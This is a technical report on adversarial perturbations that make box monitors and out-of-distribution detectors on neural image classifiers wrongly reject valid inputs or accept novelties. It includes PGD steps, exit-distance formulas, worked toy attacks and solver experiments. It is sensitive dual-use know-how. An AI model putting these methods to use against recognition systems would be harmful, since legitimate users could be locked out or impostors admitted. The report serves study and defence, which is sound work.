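# Denial-of-service attacks on neural recognition systems: small changes that make a valid input be rejected

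## Recognition systems that can refuse an input

Neural recognition systems identify what an input shows, such as a digit on a cheque, a road sign, or the face of an employee at a door. Some can also refuse an input, because they pair the neural network with a monitor, a component that watches the network and accepts or rejects each of its predictions. Designers add the monitor to catch novelties, which are inputs that belong to none of the classes in the network's training data. But an attacker can make the monitor reject a valid input by making a change too small for a person to see. The system then turns away a user it should have admitted. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021), in *Hack The Box*, described this outcome as a denial of service to a legitimate user of face recognition.

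### Why a classifier always names a class

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its final layer computes one raw number per class, and the softmax function converts those numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With raw outputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$, the share of class $i$ is

$$\sigma(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{x_j}}$$

and the system reports the class with the largest share. Take three classes with raw outputs 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the first class receives 148.4 out of 152.1, or 98%. Nothing remains for "none of these". Softmax also discards the overall level of the outputs, because only the differences between them matter: raw outputs of 0, −4 and −5 yield exactly the same shares. A network can therefore respond weakly to an unfamiliar picture on every class and still report 98%.

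This design assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) broke this assumption by training networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then feeding them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The digit classifier gave some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1 for about 4,000 of these pictures, so a rule that accepted every prediction above 0.95 would have accepted all of them.

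Adding a class for "everything else" would require training examples of everything else, and Salehi and colleagues point out that nobody can model all possible unknown distributions. Designers therefore use a separate monitor. Research on such monitors goes by several names. Salehi and colleagues use "novelty detection" only for systems with one known class and "open-set recognition" for systems with several. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar use "novelty" regardless of the number of known classes, as this report does.

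### One input, from pixels to verdict

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built a monitor that lets a neural network answer "do not know". The monitor reads the values of neurons in layers close to the network's output. The method assumes that inputs of the same class produce similar values there and that inputs of different classes produce different ones. The designer uses the training data to derive a region for each class that encloses the values considered normal for that class. In a box monitor, this region is a box defined by one interval per neuron, or a union of such boxes.

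Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the check with a toy network that has two neurons in the watched layer. For one class, A, the region runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network predicts A for an input that gives these neurons the values 0.02 and 0.33, the monitor accepts the prediction because both values are inside the region, and the system outputs "A". If the first neuron instead reached 0.06, the network might still predict A, and A might still be correct, but the monitor would reject the prediction and the system would issue a warning in its place.

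Two features of this check matter to an attacker. The monitor compares values only with the region of the predicted class, so when the network has predicted A, it makes no difference whether the values would be normal for class B. The monitor also either accepts or rejects an input, with nothing in between, so a first value of 0.041 leads to the same rejection as a value of 4.1.

Box monitors are still being developed. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also builds regions from training data and checks new inputs against them at run time. Another family, the out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, scores how well each input fits the training data and rejects inputs whose scores fall on one side of a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses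 the largest softmax probability as the score. Face verification rejects a new photograph if its similarity to an enrolled one falls below a threshold. A valid input in this case is a picture of the enrolled user.

### False rejection, false acceptance and a treacherous third term

A false rejection occurs when the system rejects a valid input, and a false acceptance occurs when it accepts an input that it should reject. Both errors happen even without an attacker. Designers trade one against the other, because with a larger enclosing region or a more lenient threshold, the system rejects fewer valid inputs but accepts more novelties.

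Most papers report these errors as false positives and false negatives, but they differ on which is which. Henzinger and colleagues count a rejection as the positive, so a false positive is a valid input that was rejected. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count the valid input as the positive, so a false positive is a novel input that was accepted. Among later papers, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows Liang and colleagues, while *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) and *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treat the novel input as the positive.

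The choice of which class to call positive can reverse the meaning of a result. OOD papers often quote the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Suppose that rate is 10%. If valid inputs are the positive class, as in the definition of Liang and colleagues, the detector accepts 95% of valid inputs and wrongly accepts 10% of novelties. If novelties are the positive class, as in *MorphSNN* (2026), it catches 95% of novelties and wrongly rejects 10% of valid inputs. The rest of this report uses "false rejection" and "false acceptance" instead, because their meanings don't depend on which class is positive.

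AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a detector separates valid inputs from novelties. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random valid input above a random novelty. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Suppose three valid inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for fit with the training data, and three novelties score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The valid input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

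If an attacker lowers one valid input's score from 0.8 to 0.1, the valid inputs outscore the novel ones in only five pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.56. Raising one novel input's score from 0.3 to 0.95 instead gives the same count and the same AUROC. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the first attack leaves two valid inputs rejected, while the second leaves two novel inputs accepted. The fall in AUROC measures how much an attack has disrupted the ranking, but not which kind of error it produced.

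### How an attacker finds the change

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the altered input as $x' = x + \delta$, where the size of $\delta$ may not exceed a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Size can be measured in several ways, and the most common choice for images is to limit the largest change to any one pixel. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a pixel of brightness 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may take any value from 112 to 128, and every pixel may change at once. Some attackers instead choose a particular error and search for the smallest change that causes it, as Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar did.

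Within a fixed budget, the standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the result to the permitted range. In practice the attacker proceeds as follows.

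1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction that increases $L$.
3. Move every pixel one small step in its direction, ignoring how steep the gradient is.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and return to step 2.

With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step of 2, a pixel whose original brightness is 120 might start at 123 and rise to 125 and then 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection lowers it to 128.

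In an attack on an ordinary classifier, $L$ is the classifier's error. Karunanayake and colleagues explain that an attacker targeting an OOD detector instead follows the gradient of the detector's score. The attacker lowers the score to push a valid input towards rejection or raises it to push a novelty towards acceptance, so the two attacks can differ only in sign. A box monitor's yes-or-no verdict supplies no gradient, so the attacker must use another search method or work on the neuron values that determine the verdict.

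Although a successful PGD attack demonstrates a weakness, a failed one is only evidence of strength. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final values of $L$ clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would seldom do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist.

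PGD needs the gradient, which normally requires access to the network's internals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge, who may at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between; they might know the architecture but not the trained parameters. Black-box attackers can estimate a gradient from the scores they get back, or search using only accept-or-reject answers. According to NIST, recent methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service, but would attract attention making that many attempts at a guarded door. An attacker can also build a substitute network, craft the perturbation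 there with full access, and rely on it to work against the real system too.

### Three aims for one technique

Attackers can use similar perturbations for different purposes. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish three: fooling the classifier, making a valid input look novel, and making a novel input look valid. The table shows each one for a system that recognises enrolled users.

| Aim | Starting input | Predicted class afterwards | Monitor's verdict afterwards | Result |
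|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the class | Valid | A different one | Accept | The system takes one user for another |
| Force a false rejection | Valid | Unchanged | Reject | The system turns the user away |
| Force a false acceptance | Novelty | Any known class | Accept | The system admits a stranger |

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar state the middle row as two constraints. Starting from an input $x^0$ that the monitor accepts as class $c$, the attacker looks for a nearby $x$ that the network still classifies as $c$ but the monitor rejects. The first constraint ensures that the error comes from the monitor, since the classifier alone would have been right.

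An attacker who only wants the user turned away does not need to keep the network's internal values inside the region the monitor accepts. Suppose an attack changes the predicted class, but the internal values fall outside the region of the new class, so the monitor rejects the input. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar count this as a failed attack, which is fair if the attacker meant to impersonate someone, but an attacker who meant to lock the user out has succeeded. They also call it a puzzling question whether a monitor should reject such inputs at all, since they lie so close to valid ones. The answer depends on which error does more harm. A monitor that rejects every tampered image blocks impersonation, but it also lets anyone who can tamper with a user's image keep that user out.

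### Denial of service without a flood

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes attacks on integrity, which get harmful inputs such as viruses past a filter, from attacks on availability, which make the filter block benign ones. Its example of an attack on availability is an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block traffic to a competitor's web store as if it were an intrusion. In this older vocabulary from computer security, false acceptance attacks are attacks on integrity, and false rejection attacks are attacks on availability.

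Barreno and colleagues say that availability attacks cause denial of service. NIST's glossary defines denial of service as "the prevention of authorized access to resources" or the delaying of time-critical operations. Neither requires the flood of traffic or server crash that the phrase usually brings to mind. A door that stays shut for an authorized employee meets the first part of the definition, even if it opens normally for everyone else.

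NIST's taxonomy of attacks lists evasion, the alteration of inputs to a trained system, under integrity. A forced rejection uses evasion, but its effect fits NIST's description of an availability breakdown, which disrupts users' "timely and reliable access" to a service. Barreno and colleagues instead sort attacks by effect. This is more useful for comparing false acceptance with false rejection, because the technique can be nearly identical in both. The attacks differ in who is harmed and whose input the attacker has to control. An impostor alters a picture of himself, while someone who wants to lock out a colleague has to alter the colleague's picture or what the camera sees of the colleague.

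Other availability attacks exhaust computing power. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, survey inputs of ordinary size that make a network do far more computation than usual, which delays its answer or drains a battery. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) cites early results in which such "sponge examples" raised energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold on language models, and a single input slowed a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds. These attacks may leave the prediction unchanged, and Gu and colleagues warn that an operator who tracks only accuracy may miss them. A forced rejection, by contrast, takes the normal amount of computation and arrives on time, so monitoring load and response times alone will not reveal it.

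## The box monitor and how a small change leads out of the box

Henzinger and colleagues add their monitor to a network that has already finished training, and they leave the network itself as it is. The designer picks a layer near the output, runs the labelled training data through the network once more and records the values in that layer. The designer then builds the boxes, one class at a time:

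1. Collect the layer's values for every training input of the class that the network classified correctly.
2. Divide these values into clusters, so that inputs with similar values end up together.
3. Draw the tightest possible box round each cluster by noting each neuron's smallest and largest value.

At run time, the monitor accepts a prediction if at least one box of the predicted class contains the new input's values.

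The monitor excludes misclassified training inputs because, in trials, it missed fewer novelties without them. Henzinger and colleagues cluster the points with k-means, an algorithm that divides points among a chosen number of centres. The right number isn't known in advance, so they add clusters until another one improves the fit by less than a set threshold.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) uses an example to show why clustering helps. Five inputs give two neurons the values (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single tight box around all five is mostly empty, and a novel input that lands in the empty part is accepted. With one box for the first three points and another for the last two, the total area falls to an eighth. But the walls move closer to the valid inputs. The point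 (0.2, 0.8) is 0.1 from the nearest wall of the single box, but lies on a wall of its smaller one.

### A guarantee for the training inputs and nothing around them

Each box contains all the points in its cluster, so Henzinger and colleagues can prove that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it. The proof covers only the exact input, so it no longer applies if someone alters one pixel. A tight box also has at least one training point on each wall, and an arbitrarily small outward push on such a point makes the monitor reject the input.

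A second, stronger guarantee is that a correct prediction never triggers a warning once the boxes have "converged". Henzinger and colleagues use this term for boxes that no new input of a known class would enlarge. If those inputs include images that an attacker has altered, convergence would rule out forced rejections. But no finite set of images can establish convergence, and the boxes in use are built from a finite set.

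The monitor rejects an input even if only one neuron leaves its interval. Cheng and colleagues report that two papers introduced this kind of monitor independently at about the same time. The other paper's goal helps to explain the strictness. It was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network never produces a dangerous output. Proving this for every possible image is infeasible for large networks, so the engineers prove safety only for layer values inside the box and rely on the monitor to warn them when values leave it. The proof does not cover any point outside the box, however close.

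### Speed and false warnings on ordinary images

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on four public image collections: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They trained each network on some of the classes and used the others as novelties. They took the two network designs from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), which describes an earlier monitor that records only whether each neuron is on or off.

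The box monitor uses little memory and time. It stores two numbers per neuron for each box, regardless of the amount of training data, and took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. The on/off monitor took 17 seconds for the 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with about 2 seconds for the box monitor, and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

False warnings are harder to judge. To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues also built the boxes from the test images in one set of runs, and the false warnings disappeared. The first guarantee made this certain, because they then tested the monitor on the same images. With the larger boxes, the monitor often caught almost as many novelties as before, but the runs don't show how often a monitor with converged boxes would reject fresh images.

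Valid inputs that the monitor rejects can lie just outside a box. On MNIST with five known classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by 9% would have removed every false warning. For the traffic-sign collection, they enlarged the boxes by 10% because it has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which was too few for the boxes to settle.

In the follow-up paper *Into the Unknown*, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020) measured how many of a monitor's warnings were correct, meaning that the network's prediction was wrong. They started with about half of the classes and retrained the network as new ones appeared. The table shows their figures for the box monitor beside the running times from the original paper.

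| Collection | Classes | Time to check the test images | Share of box monitor's warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.1 s | 0.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 4.4 s | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5.6 s | 0.61 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 9.2 s | 0.70 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the box monitor did only slightly better than a monitor that issued warnings at random, which scored 0.50. This weak result is partly due to the retraining, which used few examples of each new class and made the networks less accurate. Still, between 30% and 46% of the box monitor's warnings on these four datasets were about correct predictions.

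Wu and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they tested box monitors on equal numbers of digits and clothing pictures. The monitors rejected very few valid digits but let many clothing pictures through. Smaller clusters let fewer clothing pictures through, and the monitors began to accept fewer digits only when the clusters became very small. How often a box monitor makes each error therefore depends heavily on how the designer tunes it.

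Harmless changes to an input can also move it out of a tight box, even when nobody is attacking the system. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) put boxes around the internal values that medical questions produce in a small language model, then tested the monitor on reworded questions of the same kind. When they enlarged the boxes by the smallest amount they tried, the monitor rejected 64.4% of the reworded questions. With the largest enlargement it rejected 9%, but it caught only 55% of law questions, down from 92%. Designers can also build tolerance for small changes into the boxes from the start, as in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020).

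Henzinger and colleagues attribute a false warning to a box that is too tight when the values lie just outside it, and to insufficient training data when they lie far outside. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works will leave values just outside a box. To an operator reviewing the warnings, the forced rejection would look like an ordinary sign that the boxes need enlarging.

### How far a valid input is from the nearest wall

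An attacker who wants a user turned away needs the smallest change that takes the user's image outside the box. The gradient gives an estimate of the size of this change. This estimate and the worked example below are this report's own calculations, because Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor only on unaltered images.

Take one neuron in the watched layer. Its value for the user's image is $v$, and its interval runs from $l$ to $u$. The gradient $g$ has one entry per pixel, $g_i$, which gives the rate at which $v$ changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. If the attacker changes each pixel by a small amount $\delta_i$, the new value is approximately

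$$v(x+\delta) \approx v(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. To raise $v$ as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive $g_i$ by the full $\varepsilon$ and darkens every pixel with a negative one by the same amount. All the contributions then have the same sign, and $v$ rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The opposite changes lower it by as much. The neuron leaves its interval once this movement exceeds the distance to the nearer wall, so the smallest sufficient change per pixel is about

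$$\varepsilon_{\text{exit}} \approx \frac{\min(u-v,\; v-l)}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

The attacker computes this for every neuron and picks the neuron with the smallest result. A neuron is a good target if its value lies close to a wall of the box or if it responds strongly to the image as a whole.

For example, if a neuron's gradient has magnitude 0.02 at each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, the magnitudes sum to 15.68. If the neuron's value is 0.49 from the nearer wall of the box, the attacker must change each pixel by 0.49/15.68, or about 0.031, which is about 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. Each pixel's change moves the neuron's value by only about 0.0006, but all 784 changes move it in the same direction.

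Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. If every pixel moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the neuron typically moves by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. With an evenly spread gradient, this is smaller than the movement an attacker can cause by a factor of $\sqrt{784} = 28$. In the example, noise of 8 brightness levels would typically move the neuron by 0.0175, and the wall is 0.49 away. The factor is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. It is smaller if the neuron depends on only a few pixels, for example 10 if it depends equally on 100. A monitor may therefore tolerate camera noise very well and rarely give false warnings on ordinary images, yet still have walls within an attacker's reach.

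The estimate is exact for many networks as long as the change is small enough. Most of these networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, in their hidden layers. Their input space divides into regions. Within each region the same neurons are on, so every neuron's value before ReLU is a linear function of the input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* explains that the inputs a box accepts within a region therefore satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities and form a solid with flat faces. The full set of accepted inputs is a union of these solids. If ten of the recorded intervals contain zero, there can be up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, solids. The estimate can go wrong once the altered image crosses into another region, where the gradients differ.

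It also assumes that the predicted class stays the same and that the class has only one box. If there are several, values that leave one box might land in another, and the monitor would still accept the input. Watching more layers helps the attacker, because Henzinger and colleagues' monitor accepts an input only if the values in every watched layer lie inside their boxes. Each extra layer adds boundaries, and crossing any one of them is enough to get the input rejected. In their MNIST tests, watching more layers produced more warnings, most of them correct.

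### The toy network, worked through

The toy network introduced earlier is small enough to check by hand. Henzinger and colleagues list nine training inputs, each with two coordinates, and the values that each one gives the two watched neurons. The following formula reproduces all nine:

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Five of the inputs belong to class A.

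| Input | First neuron before ReLU | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| (0.7, 0.1) | −0.06 | 0 | 0.27 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | −0.08 | 0 | 0.30 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | −0.02 | 0 | 0.39 |

The tightest box round them is the region given earlier, [0, 0.04] for the first neuron and [0.27, 0.39] for the second.

Take a new valid input, (0.7, 0.15). The first neuron receives −0.14 + 0.12 = −0.02, which ReLU turns into 0. The second receives 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. Both values are inside the box, so the monitor accepts the input.

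The second neuron is 0.03 above its lower wall and 0.09 below its upper one. Its gradient is (0.3, 0.6), and the absolute values of the entries add up to 0.9, so its estimated exit distance is 0.03/0.9, or about 0.033. The first neuron is at its lower wall, zero, but can't cross it because ReLU never produces a negative value. To cross the upper wall, its sum before ReLU has to rise from −0.02 to more than 0.04. The absolute values of its gradient entries add up to 1.0, so this takes a change of about 0.06, more than the second neuron needs.

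Both entries of the second neuron's gradient are positive, so the attacker lowers both coordinates. Lowering them by 0.034 gives (0.666, 0.116), where the first neuron's value is still 0 and the second's is 0.2694. The second value is below 0.27, so the monitor rejects the input.

The reverse attack starts from (0.1, 0.1), assuming that the network predicts class A before and after the change. The neuron values are 0.06 and 0.09, so the monitor rejects the input on both neurons. To get it accepted, the attacker has to lower the first value to 0.04 or less and raise the second to at least 0.27.

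If only the second neuron counted, raising both coordinates by 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 would be enough. But at the resulting input, (0.3, 0.3), the first neuron's value is 0.18, much further from its interval than before. Raising the second coordinate moves the second neuron's value toward its interval but moves the first neuron's value away from its own. The smallest change that brings both values into their intervals raises the first coordinate by about 0.433 and the second by about 0.083. The values are then 0.04 and 0.27, at a corner of the box.

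### One bound to leave, every bound to enter

The difference between the two attacks comes from the logic of the box. Lukina and colleagues use a distance that makes it easy to see. They divide each neuron's distance from the centre of a cluster by the radius of the box in that direction, and take the largest result:

$$d = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's value, $c_i$ the centre and $r_i$ the radius. If the centre is the midpoint of the box, a point lies inside exactly when $d$ is at most 1. An attacker can push $d$ above 1 by moving a single neuron far enough. To bring $d$ down to 1, the attacker has to move every out-of-bounds neuron back within its bounds while keeping the others within theirs. For a layer of 40 neurons, an input must satisfy all 80 bounds to be inside the box.

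In the toy example, entering the box took a change of 0.433, 13 times the 0.033 needed to leave it. Much of that gap comes from the choice of starting points. The valid input was 0.03 from a wall, while the rejected one was 0.18 below the box's range on the second neuron alone. An attacker who starts instead from (0.666, 0.116), the input that the first attack pushed out, can get back in by raising both coordinates by less than 0.001. The example therefore doesn't show that false acceptances generally require larger changes than false rejections.

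The second neuron's interval is 0.12 wide, so every accepted input is within 0.06 of one of its walls. If the coordinates are free to move either way, a change slightly larger than 0.06/0.9, or about 0.067, is enough to take any accepted input out of this box. Rejected inputs can be any distance from the box, so there is no similar limit on the change needed to bring them inside.

Real images also give an attacker more freedom than two coordinates do. With 784 pixels and 40 neurons, there are usually many ways to change one neuron's value without disturbing the rest, so the conflict that made it so hard to enter the box in the toy example may be much weaker. Someone seeking a false acceptance can also try several starting images and aim for whichever class is easiest to reach. Some novelties, like the clothing pictures that already fell inside the digit boxes, need no change at all. Comparing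 the two attacks on a trained network requires experiments, and Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar carried out both attacks.

A designer can also relax the rule that one broken bound is enough to trigger a warning. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a related monitor that sets each neuron's interval from its average and spread, and warns only if more than a fixed number of neurons leave their intervals. With a tolerance of two, an attacker would have to push out at least three neurons with the same change. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* uses the number of broken bounds as a score, so the designer can choose the threshold afterwards. Both approaches make it harder to force a rejection, but they make false acceptance easier, because an input can be accepted with a few bounds still broken. They also give up the link to formal verification, which covers only values fully inside the box.

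## The 2021 attack on box monitors

In *Hack The Box*, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar made Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor reject valid inputs and accept invalid ones. They called these attacks "from valid to invalid" and "from invalid to valid". They tested them on handwritten digits and two toy networks, but not on the face recognition system they used as an example.

### Forced rejection as an optimisation problem

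For an accepted image $x^0$ of class $c$, the forced rejection described earlier becomes a search for the nearest image $x$ that meets two constraints:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \lVert x - x^0 \rVert \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \mathrm{monitor}(x, c) = 0 \\
& \mathrm{predict}(x) = \mathrm{predict}(x^0) = c
\end{aligned}
$$

Here 1 stands for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar measured the distance as both L1 and L2. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Unlike a perturbation budget, neither limits the change to any single pixel.

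The choice of distance affects what the altered image looks like. In the toy network of the previous section, the valid input (0.7, 0.15) leaves its box once the second neuron's value falls by slightly more than 0.03, and that neuron responds twice as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first. The smallest L1 change lowers only the second coordinate, by 0.05. The smallest L2 change lowers the coordinates by 0.02 and 0.04, in proportion to the neuron's response. An attacker with a perturbation budget lowers both by 0.033. On an image, minimising L1 therefore tends to alter a few influential pixels heavily, which may show up as specks, while minimising L2 spreads smaller changes over more pixels.

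The L1 distance has a technical drawback: an absolute value has no derivative at zero, which is exactly where the search begins. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar avoid this with a standard device. They add one variable $z_i$ per pixel and minimise $\sum_i z_i$ under two extra constraints:

$$z_i + (x_i - x_i^0) \ge 0, \qquad z_i - (x_i - x_i^0) \ge 0$$

If a pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.3, the first constraint requires $z_i$ to be at least 0.2 and the second requires it to be at least −0.2. The smallest value that satisfies both is 0.2, the size of the change. Adding a $z_i$ for each pixel doubles the number of variables, from 784 to 1,568 for an MNIST digit.

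The resulting optimization problem has a linear objective but non-linear constraints, because the predicted class and the monitor's output both depend on the image through the whole network. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar describe it as a linear programming problem, a kind that solvers can handle quickly even with very many variables, but they concede later in the paper that the constraints are "strongly non-linear".

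### The reverse problem

For a forced acceptance, the attacker starts from an image that the monitor rejects and requires $\mathrm{monitor}(x, \mathrm{predict}(x)) = 1$. The rest of the problem stays the same, including the constraint on the predicted class. Suppose a stranger stands at a door, the network classifies him as Alice, and the monitor rejects the prediction. The attacker looks for the smallest change to his picture that makes the monitor accept him as Alice.

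In a forced acceptance, having to keep the predicted class mostly hinders the attacker. A stranger trying to get through a door doesn't care whether the system takes him for Alice or Bob, so he could drop the constraint and aim for the nearest region. The problem Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar posed is therefore at least as hard as the one a real intruder faces.

Getting a rejected input accepted may be easier in another respect. An image counts as "invalid" if the monitor rejects it, whatever it really shows, so a digit that the monitor wrongly rejected also counts. Such digits can lie just outside a box, and a tiny change may bring them inside. A successful attack in this direction therefore does not necessarily mean that the monitor accepted a true novelty.

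### Four solvers and four small networks

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar tried to solve these problems with four general-purpose solvers from SciPy, a scientific computing library. They tested the solvers on four networks: one that computes a function like exclusive-or, a small circuit built on the hyperbolic tangent, and two MNIST classifiers, one for two classes and one for three. They drew 20 random starting inputs for each network and counted how often each solver found a solution.

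SLSQP and COBYLA are local solvers, which improve on a single starting point step by step, while SHGO and differential evolution are global solvers, which search the whole permitted range.

| Solver | How it searches | Outcome on MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| SLSQP | Uses gradients to build a simpler model of the problem around the current image, and moves to that model's best point | Failed |
| COBYLA | Does the same with a cruder model, fitted to the results at nearby points | Failed |
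| Differential evolution | Keeps a population of images and combines them to make new candidates | Often succeeded, sometimes more often than SHGO, but left visible noise |
| SHGO | Samples points across the range, joins them into a mesh and searches from the most promising ones | Gave the best balance of success and preserved digit shape |

SHGO was also much faster, finishing in a few minutes, whereas most of the solvers took 10 to 15 hours on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

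Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar attribute the local solvers' failure to the number of pixels. They argue that changing many pixels adds up to a large distance, which kept the search close to its starting point. But the failure could also be due to the lack of a gradient in the monitor's output. While an image is well inside its box, a local solver has no information about which direction leads to the boundary, regardless of the number of pixels.

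An attacker who can read the neuron values could get around this by optimizing a quantity that changes smoothly instead of the verdict. Lukina and colleagues' distance $d$, which passes 1 as the values leave the box, would work. The attacker could then use PGD to raise $d$ step by step while checking that the predicted class stays the same. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar didn't try such a gradient attack on the monitor. The failures of SLSQP and COBYLA are therefore weak evidence that box monitors resist local search, and the hours of computing time don't indicate how long a well-designed attack would take.

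SHGO's success shows that an attacker doesn't need gradients. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar point out that SHGO needs only pairs of inputs and outputs, which makes it suitable for black-box use. They don't report how many queries it made, so it's unclear whether the attack is practical for someone without a copy of the system.

### What the success counts measure

With 20 inputs per network, each success or failure changes a solver's success rate by five percentage points. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about 83%. One clear example is enough to show that forced rejections exist, but 20 inputs are too few to rank solvers that perform similarly or to compare the two directions of attack closely.

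Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar counted an attempt as successful if the solver found any image that satisfied the constraints, regardless of its distance from the original. The noisy images from differential evolution, which they say a human observer would easily notice, count the same as SHGO's cleaner ones. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that the attacker can usually force a rejection unnoticed. The counts also don't include distances, so we can't tell from them whether leaving a box takes a smaller change than entering one.

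For a second set of examples, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar trained a classifier and monitor on all ten digits and showed several images before and after the SHGO attack. The altered digits keep their shapes, but the monitor rejects them. They could still look tampered with, and Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar did not measure the size of the changes or ask people whether they noticed them.

Face recognition would also be a different kind of test. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. A global solver that samples the whole range, as SHGO does, needs far more computation as the number of variables grows. A gradient attack tends to get easier, because it can add up small contributions from more pixels. We can't tell from the digit experiments which effect would dominate, and many face systems don't use boxes.

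### Images made to fool the classifier

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar then tested whether the monitor would catch ordinary adversarial images, which are made to change the network's prediction without taking the monitor into account. Henzinger and colleagues hadn't designed the monitor for this. The test used Foolbox, a library of published attacks, to generate images from 100 MNIST digits against a classifier for all ten classes. With one box per class and no enlargement, most of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the monitor.

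A likely reason is the empty space inside a single large box, as in Wu and colleagues' example. This would also explain why the monitors caught more of the adversarial images with two or three boxes per class, and fewer when the boxes were enlarged by a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.25.

Each image that the monitor catches is still a valid digit, so rejecting it is a denial of service. Extra boxes therefore turn some impersonations into denials of service, and a larger tolerance does the reverse. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar report the effect of these settings only for images made to fool the classifier, so they give no measurement of how much harder a wider box makes the direct attack from valid to invalid.

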